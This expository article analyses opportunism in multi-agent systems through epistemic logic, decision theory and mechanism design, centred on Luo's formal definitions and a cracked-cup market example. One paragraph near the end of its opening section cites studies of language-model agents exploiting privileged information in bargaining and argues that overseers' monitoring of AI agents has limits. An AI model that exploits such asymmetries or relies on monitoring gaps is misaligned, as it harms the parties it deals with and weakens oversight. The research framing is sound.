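# Opportunism in multi-agent systems: formal analysis with the logic of knowledge, decision theory and social choice

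## Opportunism, and the three theories used to analyse it

Opportunism is behaviour in which one party gains at another's expense by using something that it knows and the other does not. The economist Oliver Williamson made the word a technical term in the 1970s. Computer scientists later adopted it for multi-agent systems, such as online markets, in which several decision-makers (people, firms, or programs that act for them) pursue their own aims and affect one another. Some of them almost always know things that others do not, which creates opportunities for opportunism. A designer who wants to prevent it has to work out when it is possible and when it would benefit the party acting.

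In the standard example of opportunism, a market seller knows that a cup has a crack in the bottom and sells it without telling the buyer. She likes how the cup looks, pays for it, and discovers the leak when she fills it with water at home. Luo, Dignum and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Opportunism Based on Situation Calculus*, add that the seller has ruled out returns in advance. The sale would not be opportunistic if the seller had not noticed the crack, if he had shown it to the buyer before she paid, or if she had wanted the cup as an ornament, because then the leak would not have harmed her.

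### Williamson's concept and its critics

Williamson defined opportunism in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) as "self-interest seeking with guile". Guile goes beyond hard bargaining to include lying and withholding or distorting information. The concept belongs to transaction cost economics, which explains how businesses organise themselves by the cost of making deals and of holding partners to them. Contracts have gaps that a partner with guile will exploit. Inspections and guarantees help, but they cost money, and at some point it becomes cheaper to bring the deal inside one firm. A café chain that keeps receiving cracked cups, for example, might buy the pottery that makes them. Luo (2018), in *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems*, describes this remedy as expanding the boundary of the firm until both parties have a common interest in the transaction.

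Critics complained that Williamson assumes opportunism far too widely, as if every trader were waiting for a chance to cheat. Chen, Peng and Saparito, whose 2002 article Luo cites, discussed differences between individualist and collectivist societies and stressed how hard opportunism is to predict. A defender of Williamson can answer that the assumption need not cover everyone. A trader who cannot tell cheats from honest partners has to guard against both, and must pay for safeguards even where cheats are rare. That may be enough to explain why firms exist, but it does not help someone who runs a market decide where to send inspectors. That person needs to know the conditions under which a particular agent, with particular knowledge and aims, would cheat, and the formal work is meant to identify them.

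The definition of opportunism is also disputed. Luo attributes this to the habit of judging opportunism against some norm or principle, since people disagree about which one to use. Das and Rahman, writing on business alliances, require deceit and a gain at the partners' expense. Paul Seabright's definition covers anyone who seeks to benefit from the efforts of others without contributing, which would include a flatmate who never washes up and doesn't hide it. Luo, Dignum and Meyer also count free riding as opportunism, but in their model the free rider must know something about the effects of his action that the others do not, so a flatmate whose habits are no secret does not qualify.

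### How private information harms a whole market

A buyer cheated over a cup loses the price of the cup, but George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market showed that private information can do damage on a larger scale, even when nobody cheats. To illustrate with figures that are not Akerlof's, suppose a town has equal numbers of poor, fair and good used cars. Their owners value them at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and buyers value them 20 per cent higher, at 1,200, 2,400 and 3,600. Every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows a car's grade, so a buyer will pay at most the average worth of the cars on offer.

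| Cars on offer | Most that a buyer will pay | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, fair, good | 2,400 | Owners of good cars, who want at least 3,000 |
| Poor, fair | 1,800 | Owners of fair cars, who want at least 2,000 |
| Poor | 1,200 | Nobody |

Only the poor cars sell, so trade creates a gain of 200 for each set of three cars, out of a possible 200 + 400 + 600 = 1,200.

In Akerlof's car market, the mere possibility of opportunism is enough to destroy most of the gains from trade. Owners of good cars would gladly reveal the truth, but, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains in its summary of Akerlof, a buyer cannot take the seller's report at face value because the owner of a bad car would report the same thing. Nobody has lied, and the people who buy poor cars pay no more than the cars are worth to them, so if we measured the damage by counting cheated buyers, we would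 find none.

*Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) studies a seller who knows whether her product is of high or low quality and a buyer who can only form an expectation. Besides their own gain, the traders may consider how they would fare if everybody acted as they do. Earlier theoretical work had found that such concerns help to repair market failures in several settings. The size of the loss therefore depends on what the agents care about as well as on what they know, and a theory of opportunism has to represent both.

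### The logic of knowledge

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, treats ignorance as an inability to rule out possibilities. Its models consist of a set of states, each a complete way that things might be, and a relation for each agent that links the states the agent cannot tell apart. Logicians call such a model a Kripke structure, after Saul Kripke, or a possible-worlds model. The cup example starts with two states, s1, in which the cup is broken, and s2, in which it is sound. The seller can tell s1 from s2 but the buyer cannot, as the upper dotted line in the drawing shows.

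```
   s1: cup broken  . . . . buyer . . . .  s2: cup sound
        |                                      |
       sell                                   sell
        |                                      |
        v                                      v
   s3: buyer owns  . . . . buyer . . . .  s4: buyer owns
       a broken cup,                          a sound cup,
       seller has                             seller has
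       the money                              the money
```

The formula b stands for "the cup is broken". Agent i knows a formula φ at a state, written K_i φ, exactly when φ is true at every state that i cannot tell apart from that one. Suppose the actual state is s1. The seller considers only s1 possible, and b is true there, so K_seller b holds. The buyer considers both s1 and s2 possible, and b is true at s1 but false at s2, so she knows neither b nor ¬b ("not b"). The seller also knows that the buyer does not know b, written with nested operators as K_seller ¬K_buyer b, because she does not know b at s1, the only state he considers possible. In the formal work on opportunism, "knowledge asymmetry" means this combination of the seller knowing b, the buyer not knowing it, and the seller knowing that she does not.

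The drawing also implies that the buyer knows that the seller knows whether the cup is broken. In s1 he knows that it is broken and in s2 he knows that it is sound, so he knows its condition in every state she considers possible. Like Akerlof's car buyer, she is uninformed and aware of it. To represent a buyer who does not know whether the seller has ever inspected the cup, the model needs further states in which he has not.

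The indistinguishability relation is normally an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (an agent never rules out the actual state), symmetric (if s looks like t, then t looks like s) and transitive (if s looks like t and t looks like u, then s looks like u). Logicians call the resulting system S5, and it gives knowledge these properties:

- K_i φ → φ. Whatever an agent knows is true. This comes from reflexivity.
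- K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. An agent who knows something knows that it knows it. This comes from transitivity.
- ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ. An agent who does not know something knows that it does not.

The last property follows from symmetry and transitivity. If i does not know φ at s, then i considers possible some state t where φ is false. For any state u that i considers possible at s, i cannot tell u from t, so i does not know φ at u either. This holds for every such u, so i knows at s that it does not know φ.

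These are idealisations. The agents know every logical consequence of what they know, and they are never wrong. An S5 model can contain a buyer who is unsure about the cup, but not one whom the seller has convinced that a broken cup is sound, because what she "knew" would then be false. This restriction matters because Williamson's guile includes lying. Logicians who study lies and deception work with belief instead of knowledge.

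A transition system is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with the name of an action. In the version used here, an action has exactly one result from any given state, and an agent can always do nothing. The formula ⟨a⟩φ means that action a is available and leads to a state where φ is true. Let h stand for "the buyer owns a broken cup" and m for "the seller has the money". At s1 the seller knows that selling brings about both: K_seller ⟨sell⟩(m ∧ h). The buyer does not know ⟨sell⟩h, because from s2 the same action gives her a sound cup. The lower dotted line reflects the modelling assumption that agents learn nothing from physical actions. The buyer is therefore still uncertain after the sale, and she learns whether the cup is broken through a separate action, filling it.

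The model now specifies exactly what the seller can do and what each side knows about the result. It doesn't predict whether he will sell the cup or keep it, because it represents both actions as arrows and doesn't rank them.

### Preferences, ignorance and dominance

Decision theory adds a ranking of states for each agent to identify which possible actions are likely. The ranking must usually be total (the agent can compare any two states) and transitive. The seller's choice is then easy, because he knows that he is in s1. If money matters most to him, he prefers the state after the sale to the one in which he keeps the cup, so he sells. If his reputation in the market matters more, he keeps it. Luo derives such rankings from an ordered list of values, arguing that people cannot put a number on everything they care about.

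The buyer's problem is harder because she does not know whether the cup is sound. Suppose it costs 10 and is worth 15 to her if sound and nothing if broken. Buying leaves her 5 better off or 10 worse off, while declining changes nothing. If she could put a probability p on the cup's being sound, she would compare 15p with 10 and buy when p is above two thirds. But the possible-worlds model includes only the states she cannot rule out, not their probabilities. Decision theorists call this choice under ignorance and have proposed several rules for it. Maximin, a pessimistic rule, picks the action with the best worst case, which here is declining. Dominance is a weaker rule that discards an action only when another is better in every possible state. It discards neither action here, since buying is better if the cup is sound and declining is better if it is broken.

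"Better whatever the truth" can mean two things. Suppose the seller offers the buyer either the cup alone or the same cup with a saucer, each for 10, and the saucer is worth 1 to her. If we compare the offers state by state, the one with the saucer is always better, because she gains 6 instead of 5 if the cup is sound and loses 9 instead of 10 if it is broken. By this test she should never take the cup alone. A stricter test rules out an action only if every result it might have is worse than every result the alternative might have. This test does not rule out taking the cup alone, because a sound cup without a saucer (a gain of 5) is better than a broken cup with one (a loss of 9).

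The research on opportunism uses the stricter test. Agents who know little therefore keep nearly all their options, including some that no sensible person would choose, so the prediction that such an agent might take a given action is weak. This matters less for opportunists, who are by definition the better-informed party. For a seller who has inspected his own cup, for example, the two tests agree.

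Even a perfect theory of individual choice would not be enough for the market's manager. She could use it to predict that a seller who puts money first will sell the broken cup. To judge whether she should tolerate that result, and how different rules would change it, she also has to consider the group.

### Social choice and mechanism design

A social choice rule is a function f that takes the preferences of all the agents and returns the set of outcomes that count as desirable. A voting system is one example. The manager's rule for the cup might accept any outcome except one in which somebody pays for a broken cup without knowing it is broken. She cannot just impose an acceptable outcome, because she does not know what each seller wants or has behind the counter. Instead, she can set the rules of the market (the mechanism) and let people choose within them.

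To judge a mechanism, the manager needs a prediction of how people will act under it, which economists call a solution concept. Luo writes g(≿) for the outcomes that the solution concept predicts when the agents have preferences ≿, and f(≿) for the desirable ones. The mechanism implements the rule if, for every possible combination of preferences, g(≿) equals f(≿) or at least lies inside it. Covering every combination is the hard part. With no rules at all, a seller who puts his reputation first keeps the broken cup, as the manager wants, but one who puts money first sells it, so the unregulated market does not implement her rule.

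Suppose she now requires sellers to refund the price of any cup that leaks, and that giving a refund is a little trouble for the seller. Selling a broken cup then leaves him worse off than keeping it, whether he cares about money or reputation, so he keeps it. A seller with a sound cup still sells. But now the buyer has private information. After the sale, the buyer knows whether the cup arrived cracked or was dropped, and the seller does not. The seller who announced "no returns" was also setting a rule of the market, and he had an interest in it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some of these problems cannot be fully solved. When a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

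Luo adapts the scheme to opportunism by treating a mechanism as a change to the possible-worlds model, made either by telling an agent a fact or by adding a rule that penalises certain outcomes. The predicted outcomes are the actions that survive the dominance test, and the undesirable ones are the opportunistic actions. The change succeeds if no action is in both sets for any combination of values that the agents may hold. This standard is lopsided for a market, because a manager could meet it by punishing every sale, which would stop all trade. It does not count Akerlof's lost trades, so a designer who wants to recover them has to write that aim into f separately.

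The three theories depend on one another here. The manager's g comes from decision theory, and the phrase "without knowing that it is broken" in her rule has no exact meaning without some account of knowledge. Economists usually supply that account by giving each agent a hidden "type" and a probability distribution over the other agents' types. Epistemic logic instead uses explicit statements about who knows what, without the probabilities.

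### The research programme

Jieting Luo applied these tools to opportunism as a doctoral student at Utrecht University, working with John-Jules Meyer, Max Knobbout and, at the start, Frank Dignum. The first papers, from 2015, defined opportunism in the situation calculus, a dialect of first-order logic for reasoning about actions. Papers on detecting opportunism followed in 2016, and on predicting it in 2017. In *Eliminating Opportunism using an Epistemic Mechanism*, Luo, Knobbout and Meyer (2018) studied how to eliminate it by giving agents information, and noted that this has to be balanced against the agents' privacy. Luo's thesis of April 2018 collects and extends this work, and a longer journal article on prediction followed in 2019.

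Luo's thesis has three research questions. How can one define opportunistic behaviour formally? How can a system detect it without seeing it directly? What framework would let a designer both reason about when agents are inclined to behave opportunistically and build mechanisms that stop them? Luo uses more than one definition of opportunism. The full version includes the agent's knowledge and intention, but the chapter on detection drops them because a monitor cannot observe mental states. Luo maintains that the versions are consistent in that the same properties can be proved of each. It still matters which version a theorem concerns, because an action can look opportunistic even when the agent had no idea of the harm.

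This line of research more or less ends with the 2019 article. Luo, Meyer and Knobbout (2020) summarised that article in a three-page conference paper, *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems*. The publication list *Jieting Luo*, which runs to 2023, has no title on opportunism after 2019, and none on the extensions proposed at the end of the thesis (opportunism over several actions and the responsibility of the opportunist). *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) keeps the transition systems and the ranked values, but its agent is a robot choosing a route to a pharmacy, and there is no better-informed party. By 2023, Luo was working on emotions and on how to infer an agent's values from them, according to the page *Luo, Jieting* in BORIS, the University of Bern's repository.

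Other researchers have since studied the same problem in AI agents built on language models. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "information asymmetry exploitation" much as Luo defines opportunism. An agent acts on privileged information, benefits, and leaves other agents or the common objective worse off. The paper studies this behaviour through experiments on two-agent bargaining rather than by proof. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the economists' remedies of restricting the outcomes agents can reach and designing incentives. It also addresses the objection that private information among AI agents is a temporary problem because better technology will let their overseers observe everything. This objection would undercut the whole subject if it held, but the paper argues that seeing an agent's internal states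 would not ensure a reliable reading of its intent, and that monitoring is costly enough for the asymmetries to persist anyway. The cost argument is the stronger one, since it would hold even if someone learned to read intent from internal states.

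## Selling a broken cup: a formal definition of opportunism

To predict or prevent opportunism, a market manager first needs a test that distinguishes it from honest trade and honest mistakes. Luo and Meyer proposed such a test in *A formal account of opportunism based on the situation calculus* (2017), and the third chapter of Luo's thesis builds on that article. Luo informally defines opportunism as deliberately exploiting private knowledge, regardless of how this affects what the other person values.

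The formal definition has a precondition (the knowledge asymmetry), an effect (one agent gains and another loses) and a mental state (the intention to gain).

### Describing the sale

The situation calculus represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. For example, do(sell, s) is the situation that results from selling the cup in situation s. A fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next. The earlier formulas b (the cup is broken), h (the buyer owns a broken cup) and m (the seller has the money) become the fluents b(s), h(s) and m(s).

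For each fluent, the modeller writes a rule, known as a successor state axiom, that fixes when it is true after an action. Suppose that the seller can also give a refund, which means that he takes back the cup and returns the money. The rules for m and h are then:

```
m(do(a, s))  ≡  a = sell  ∨  (m(s) ∧ a ≠ refund)
h(do(a, s))  ≡  (a = sell ∧ b(s))  ∨  (h(s) ∧ a ≠ refund)
```

So the seller has the money after an action if the action was the sale, or if he already had the money and the action was not a refund. Any other action, such as wrapping the cup, leaves both facts unchanged. This is Raymond Reiter's solution to the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action otherwise needs a separate statement for everything the action does not change.

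The standard calculus describes only the past of a situation, so it cannot express "I shall sell the cup now". Luo adds a formula occur(a, s), which is true when a is the next action after s. The definition of intention depends on this formula.

### What the buyer does not know

Luo writes the three parts of the knowledge asymmetry as one formula, in which Know(i, φ, s) corresponds to the earlier K_i φ at situation s:

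```
Knowasym(i, j, φ, s)  =  Know(i, φ, s) ∧ ¬Know(j, φ, s) ∧ Know(i, ¬Know(j, φ, s), s)
```

The requirement that i knows about j's ignorance excludes a seller who wrongly assumes the buyer has seen the crack. He knows something she doesn't, but he isn't exploiting it.

In Luo's definition, φ is a statement about how the sale affects both parties, not simply "the cup is broken". To express it, Luo introduces a function, Evalref, that picks out the one proposition an agent uses to compare two situations. An action promotes the agent's value if this proposition is false before the action and true afterwards, and demotes it if the proposition goes from true to false. Value opposition means that the same action promotes i's value and demotes j's.

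For the seller, the relevant fact is m. For the buyer, it has to be a fact about what she owns. The fact ¬h, "the buyer does not own a broken cup", works because the sale turns it from true to false. Luo describes the buyer as caring about whether the cup is of good quality, but that cannot be the fact in the formula, because the cup was already cracked before the sale.

The two agents in a case of opportunism therefore always look at different facts, even if both care about money, because the seller's fact is false before the sale and the buyer's is true. In earlier work, Luo and colleagues had each agent rate every situation numerically on a shared value, such as economic value, which could show how much the buyer loses. With a single fact per agent, a small overcharge and a ruinous one are indistinguishable, and a buyer who cares about both how a cup looks and whether it is sound can be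 represented as caring about only one of these. Luo accepts this restriction here for simplicity, but replaces it with an ordered list of values when predicting behaviour.

The full definition reads:

```
Opportunism(i, j, a, s)  =  Knowasym(i, j, φ, s) ∧ Intend(i, a, pro(i), s) ∧ φ

where φ = Valueopp(i, j, s, do(a, s))
```

Here pro(i) means that the action promotes i's own value. The knowledge asymmetry is a precondition for the sale to be opportunistic. Luo calls it a precondition of the action itself, but a seller can also sell a cracked cup to someone who knows about the crack.

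To check the definition against the cup example, suppose the actual situation is s1, in which the cup is broken. The buyer cannot distinguish s1 from s2, in which the cup is intact.

- Selling in s1 makes m true and ¬h false, so φ is true at s1. The seller considers only s1 possible, so he knows φ.
- Selling in s2 gives the buyer a sound cup, so ¬h stays true and φ is false there. The buyer considers s2 possible, so she does not know φ.
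- The buyer's ignorance is a fact about s1, the only situation that the seller considers possible, so he knows about it.

The sale is therefore opportunistic if the seller also intends his own gain.

The formula is longer than it has to be, because whatever an agent knows is true. If the seller knows φ, then φ is true, and if he knows that the buyer does not know φ, then she does not know it. It would be enough to require that he knows φ, knows that she does not, and intends to gain. The shorter version makes it easier to see whom the definition excludes. A seller who wrongly believes that a sound cup is cracked, and sells it intending to cheat the buyer, is not an opportunist, since he harms nobody. Neither is a seller who suspects that his cups leak and deliberately avoids testing them. If the manager punished exactly what this definition covers, sellers would have a reason not to inspect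 their stock.

### Intending the gain without the harm

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need not intend all the side effects they expect, and Luo wants the logic to reflect this. For example, a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth fixed knows that the treatment will hurt, but it would be odd to say that she intends the pain.

The usual possible-worlds approach makes that difficult. It gives the agent a set of situations that fit her intentions, and she intends whatever is true in all of them. If the tooth cannot be fixed without pain, every situation that fits her intentions includes pain, so she intends the pain.

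Neighbourhood semantics, which Dana Scott and Richard Montague developed, replaces the single set with a list of sets. The agent intends a formula if and only if the exact set of situations in which the formula is true is on her list. Suppose there are three situations: in w1 the dentist fixes the tooth and it hurts, in w2 the treatment hurts but fails, and in w3 the patient stays at home. "The dentist fixes the tooth" is true in {w1}, and "the treatment hurts" is true in {w1, w2}. If the patient's list contains {w1} but not {w1, w2}, she intends the repair but not the pain.

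The same method works for the cup. Selling brings the seller money in both s1 and s2, but it leaves the buyer with a broken cup only in s1. A seller who would have sold either cup can have {s1, s2} on his list without having {s1} on it. He then intends his gain but not her loss. He still knows about her loss, because it is part of φ and the definition requires him to know φ. Luo proves in general that an opportunist always knows he is harming the other agent but need not intend to.

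In an earlier paper, Luo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the usual approach, by separating the situations that fit the seller's intentions from those he considers possible. To keep the harm out of his intentions, however, that model has to include a situation in which the buyer is unharmed among those that fit them, even if he knows that any sale will harm her. The list of sets avoids this requirement. In the same paper, they also objected to Das and Rahman's definition because it suggests that opportunists set out to harm their partners. Their counterexample is the free rider, who uses a public good without paying for it. He knows that others will get less, but he does not intend to reduce their share.

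Neighbourhood semantics also has a limit, because it cannot distinguish two formulas that are true in exactly the same situations. When a card player who has peeked at his opponent's hand plays for a stake, he wins it in exactly the situations where his opponent loses it, so in this model he intends both the win and the loss or neither. This does not refute Luo's result that an opportunist need not intend the harm, but the result does not apply where one person's gain is itself another's loss.

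### The crack, the price and the ornament

Luo makes φ about values instead of the crack because of a variation on the example. In this version, the buyer and the seller both know that the cup is broken, but only the seller knows that a broken cup is worth less than the high price he charges. He is still using knowledge that she lacks to gain at her expense. The sale meets the definition if her relevant fact is "I have not paid more than my purchases are worth".

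In the reverse case, the buyer wants the cup as an ornament. She does not know about the crack, and the seller knows that she doesn't, but she judges the outcome by the cup's appearance, which the sale does not spoil. There is no value opposition and so no opportunism. Luo remarks that such a buyer will never find out about the crack or care about it. Under the formula, it matters only that she does not care. If she wanted the cup for drinking but left it unused in a cupboard for years, the sale would still have demoted her value on the day she bought it.

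| Case | Seller gains and buyer loses | Seller knows this | Buyer knows this | Opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller hides the crack from a buyer who wants to drink from the cup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seller has not noticed the crack | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seller points out the crack and the buyer takes the cup anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buyer wants an ornament | No | – | – | No |
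| Both know about the crack, but only the seller knows that the price is too high | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

With this choice of φ, the definition requires the seller to know what the buyer cares about. If he knows about the crack but not whether the buyer wants a drinking cup or an ornament, he does not know that the sale will harm her, so he is not an opportunist. Online sellers who never meet their customers will often be in this position.

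The definition is also too broad. Because φ describes the effect on both agents, the other agent does not know φ if she is unaware of either effect. Suppose a bully takes a child's lunch. The child knows that she loses it, but not whether he wants the food or will throw it away, so she does not know that he gains. If he does gain and is aware of her uncertainty, he meets the definition, even though her ignorance did not help him. Requiring the other agent to be ignorant of her own loss would exclude the bully and still include the seller of the cup.

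### Opportunism over several actions

Business deals usually take more than one step, so Luo extends the definition to sequences of actions. The asymmetry and the intention to gain must be present before every action, while the value opposition applies to the whole sequence. A single step can therefore count as opportunistic when the sequence does not. Suppose the seller sells the cracked cup and then gives a refund. The sale by itself meets the definition, but after the refund m is false again and ¬h is true again, so nobody has gained or lost.

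Luo adds a condition called non-compensation, under which one of the opportunist's actions makes the victim's relevant fact false and none of his later actions in the sequence makes it true again. The harm may be permanent, as when somebody dies, or he may be able to repair it and not do so. Luo argues that an opportunist will not compensate his victim of his own accord, because he acted intentionally. This seems to overlook sellers who may compensate a customer who complains loudly enough. The condition also makes the verdict depend on when the observer stops watching. A sale that looks opportunistic on Monday may be part of a harmless sequence if the seller compensates the buyer by Friday. In the closing chapter, Luo therefore leaves the designer of a monitoring system to decide how many actions to judge together.

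Conversely, a sequence can be opportunistic even if its individual steps are not, as in the case of a free rider. Suppose that 100 households each owe 10 a month for the upkeep of their building and one secretly stops paying. The other 99 share the shortfall, each paying about 0.10 more per month. If they do not care about losses that small, no single missed payment demotes their values, but years of missed payments may. Luo compares this to the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes the grains one by one.

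The example works only because Evalref can return one fact for a single step and a different one for the whole sequence. Suppose instead that each household looks at the same fact throughout, "free riding has cost me no more than 5". The cost is about 4.95 after 49 missed payments and about 5.05 after 50, so the fiftieth missed payment alone demotes everyone's value. In general, if a fact is true at the start of a sequence and false at the end, some step must change it. Most of the steps can still be harmless, which is enough for Luo's theorem that the individual actions need not all be opportunistic.

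The requirement that the asymmetry last throughout excludes some conduct that people would readily call opportunistic. Suppose a builder strips the roof from a house and then openly demands more money. The owner knows exactly how paying will affect them both, but she pays because rain is coming. The builder's advantage now comes from the missing roof, while the definition covers only advantages that come from knowledge. Since there is no longer any asymmetry about the demand, a sequence that includes it does not qualify.

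### Opportunism against a system

Luo also applies the definition to cases where the victim is the whole system rather than another agent, using the system's norms in place of its values. The norms come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, which links each situation to one or more ideal ones. An action is obligatory for an agent if it occurs in every ideal situation, permissible if it occurs in at least one, and forbidden if it occurs in none. A forbidden action demotes the system's value, and the rest of the definition stays the same.

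The same sale can be opportunistic under one version of the definition and not under the other. In a market that bans the sale of cracked cups, selling one as an ornament can be opportunistic towards the market but not towards the buyer. If there is no ban, selling one to a thirsty buyer is opportunistic only towards her.

The opportunist must know that his action demotes the system's value. This now means that a norm forbids the action, so he must know the norm. A visiting trader who has never heard of the ban is not an opportunist against the market. Luo also tries to prove that the opportunist's intention does not derive from an obligation. Since no forbidden action is obligatory, the proof shows only that he intends an action that is not obligatory. It does not establish where the intention came from.

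The knowledge condition fits some secret violations better than others. An inspector who cannot tell whether a cup is cracked does not know whether selling it would break the rule, so the asymmetry holds. If a trader instead sells after closing time while the inspector is at lunch, the inspector knows that such a sale is profitable and forbidden, but not that it is happening. Elsewhere in the thesis, Luo describes secretly violating norms as a way of being opportunistic towards the system, yet the asymmetry in the formula concerns the effects of an action, not whether anyone performs it. The definition used for detection omits knowledge altogether.

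### No choice, silence and competition

Suppose the seller's only option is to sell the broken cup. Luo and colleagues thought this looked more like self-defence than opportunism, but left the case outside their definition. In the thesis, Luo accepts that the sale is still opportunistic towards the buyer and adds that the system may permit it. The later answer is better, because the buyer's loss and the seller's use of her ignorance are the same whether or not he had an alternative. His lack of one affects whether we should blame him. Luo also points out that people sometimes remove their own options. If a seller throws away his sound cups before the market opens, he has only broken ones left to sell, and the whole sequence may be opportunistic even if we excuse the final sale.

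Withholding information is not obviously an action. Luo suggests treating doing nothing as an action, so that an agent can be opportunistic by staying silent. The broken cup example hardly needs this, since the sale does the harm and the silence only keeps the buyer ignorant. It matters more when someone would have been better off with the information. Suppose that a collector recognises a rare cup on a market stall, says nothing, and pays the 5 that the stallholder asks for a cup worth 500. If the stallholder judges the outcome by whether she has made some money, the sale promotes her value and she is not a victim. If she judges it by whether she has avoided selling anything for far less than its worth, the sale demotes her value and she is a victim. Promotion and demotion compare the world after an action with the world before it, not with what would have happened if the collector had spoken,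 so the loss of 495 appears only if the modeller builds it into the stallholder's values.

Opportunism is thus subjective in the model, and Luo presents this as a strength. The verdict depends on the values applied, and even a friend of the buyer with no part in the sale can judge the sale by his own values. This helps with social scientists' disputes over the definition, because two people who disagree about a case can check whether they are applying different values. The drawback is that the definition no longer singles out wrongdoing. Suppose that a potter discovers a better glaze and keeps the recipe secret. She intends to gain from her new cups, and she knows that they will win customers from the potter next door, that he values having the busiest stall, and that he does not expect the loss. Selling the cups meets every condition, so it is opportunistic towards him, although most people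 would call it fair competition.

Luo can reply that the two-agent definition is morally and legally neutral, and that the distinction between the glaze and the cracked cup belongs in the system's norms. But a designer who eliminated everything the definition covers would also eliminate much useful trade, so she has to decide whose losses matter before she can use it to protect anyone.

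## Predicting which agents will act opportunistically

A market manager who has decided whose losses matter still has too few inspectors to check every stall. She wants to send them to the sellers who are able to cheat and would choose to. Luo calls this combination opportunistic propensity. The ability comes from a knowledge asymmetry, and the desire comes from the seller's values. An agent has this propensity when an opportunistic action is available to him and is a rational choice given what he knows.

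Luo uses the model from the cup example but changes the definition of opportunism in two ways. Luo drops the separate operator for intention, on the ground that rational agents always intend to promote their own values, and gives each agent an ordered list of values instead of a single fact.

### Comparing states by ordered values

A value system is a finite list of formulas in strict order of importance. A value can be a plain fact, such as m, "the seller has the money", but it can also concern what an agent knows or can do. An agent who values K_i φ wants to know φ. An agent who values ⟨a⟩φ ∧ ⟨a′⟩¬φ wants to remain able to choose whether φ will hold.

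The list has no ties. Luo argues that agents can always compare two values, and that if two matter equally, we can treat them as one. The obvious way to combine them is with "and". Suppose a potter cares equally about each of her two kilns working, and we merge the two values into "both kilns work". After the first kiln breaks, this value is false whatever happens to the second, so in the model, oddly, she no longer minds losing the second.

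To compare two states, an agent finds the most important value that is true in one and false in the other, which Luo and colleagues write as highest(i, s, s′). The agent prefers the state where that value is true, and is indifferent if none of its values differ. Luo proves that these preferences are total and transitive. This is easy to see if each state is written as a binary number, with one digit per value and the most important value first, because the agent then prefers the state with the larger number.

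Luo's example has three values, u, v and w, in increasing order of importance. The agent is in state s but cannot distinguish it from s′. In both states, only u is true, and each action below has the same effect in both.

| Action | w | v | u | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The agent prefers the result of a1, although a2 would make two of his three values true.

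A third action, a3, is possible in s but not in s′. Luo leaves it out of the agent's choice because the agent does not know that he can take it, just as someone with a phone cannot call a person whose number he doesn't know. The "subjectively available" actions are those that are possible in every state the agent cannot rule out. One of these actions dominates another if every possible result of the first is better than every possible result of the second, which is the stricter of the two tests in the example of the cup and saucer. The rational alternatives are the subjectively available actions that no other such action dominates. Here a1 dominates both a2 and doing nothing, so it is the only rational alternative.

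In an earlier version of the analysis, *Reasoning about Opportunistic Propensity in Multi-agent Systems* by Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, one action dominates another if its results are at least as good. Two equally good actions therefore dominate each other, and both are ruled out. For example, a seller who can wrap a cup in red or blue paper and does not care which would have no rational alternative left if these were his best options. The paper claimed that an agent always has a rational alternative. This claim is true under the thesis's definition, which requires strictly better results.

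### Ability and desire together

Let v* be the most important of agent i's values that action a changes, and w* the most important of agent j's. In this chapter the action is opportunistic if there is a knowledge asymmetry between i and j about the statement "a promotes v* and demotes w*". Luo's main theorem says that a is both opportunistic towards j and a rational alternative for i in state s if and only if three conditions hold:

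1. In every state that i considers possible, a promotes v* and demotes w*. In at least one state that j considers possible, it does not do both.
2. Agent i prefers the state after a to the state before it, and agent j prefers the state before it.
3. No other action that i knows he can take dominates a.

The seller of the broken cup meets all three if money is the only thing he cares about. His only other option is to keep the cup, which earns nothing.

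Ability and desire are less separate here than the wording suggests. Because v* is the most important value that changes, an agent whose action promotes it always ends up better off than if he had done nothing. Doing nothing therefore never dominates an opportunistic action, and the third condition matters only when the agent has an option besides these two. The definition also excludes a seller who puts his reputation first and would lose it by selling the cup, because v* would then be his reputation, which the sale demotes.

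A seller who also has a sound cup at the same price illustrates the third condition. He cares first about having the money and second about the buyer not owning a broken cup. If we write 1 for each value that is satisfied and 0 for each that isn't, in that order, keeping both cups gives 01, selling the broken one gives 10 and selling the sound one gives 11. Selling the broken cup would be opportunistic, but selling the sound one dominates it. Once he runs out of sound cups, selling the broken one becomes his only rational alternative. A manager who knew that her sellers had these values would watch the stalls that were low on sound cups.

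The theorem supports only the prediction that an agent with a propensity for opportunism may perform the opportunistic action. The thesis says that he "will perform" it, and the summary by Luo and colleagues says that he "is likely to", though both add that he might choose another of his rational alternatives instead. An agent with ten rational alternatives has this propensity if just one of them is opportunistic, and nothing in the model makes that one more likely than any of the other nine.

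### A seller who is unsure what the buyer knows

The theorem is false as published because its first condition leaves out the third part of the knowledge asymmetry, that i knows j is ignorant.

Suppose the seller knows the condition of the cup but not whether the buyer has inspected it. She has already placed her order, so he can complete the sale in any of four states.

| State | Cup | Buyer has inspected it | Seller considers possible | Buyer considers possible |
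|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | broken | no | t1, t3 | t1, t2 |
| t2 | sound | no | t2, t4 | t1, t2 |
| t3 | broken | yes | t1, t3 | t3 |
| t4 | sound | yes | t2, t4 | t4 |

The actual state is t1. In both t1 and t3, selling brings the seller money and gives the buyer a broken cup. The buyer considers t2 possible, where the same sale gives her an unbroken one, so the first condition holds. The other two hold if the seller cares only about money. The sale is therefore opportunistic by the theorem, but it does not meet the definition, because the seller cannot rule out t3, where the buyer knows about the crack, and so he does not know that she is ignorant.

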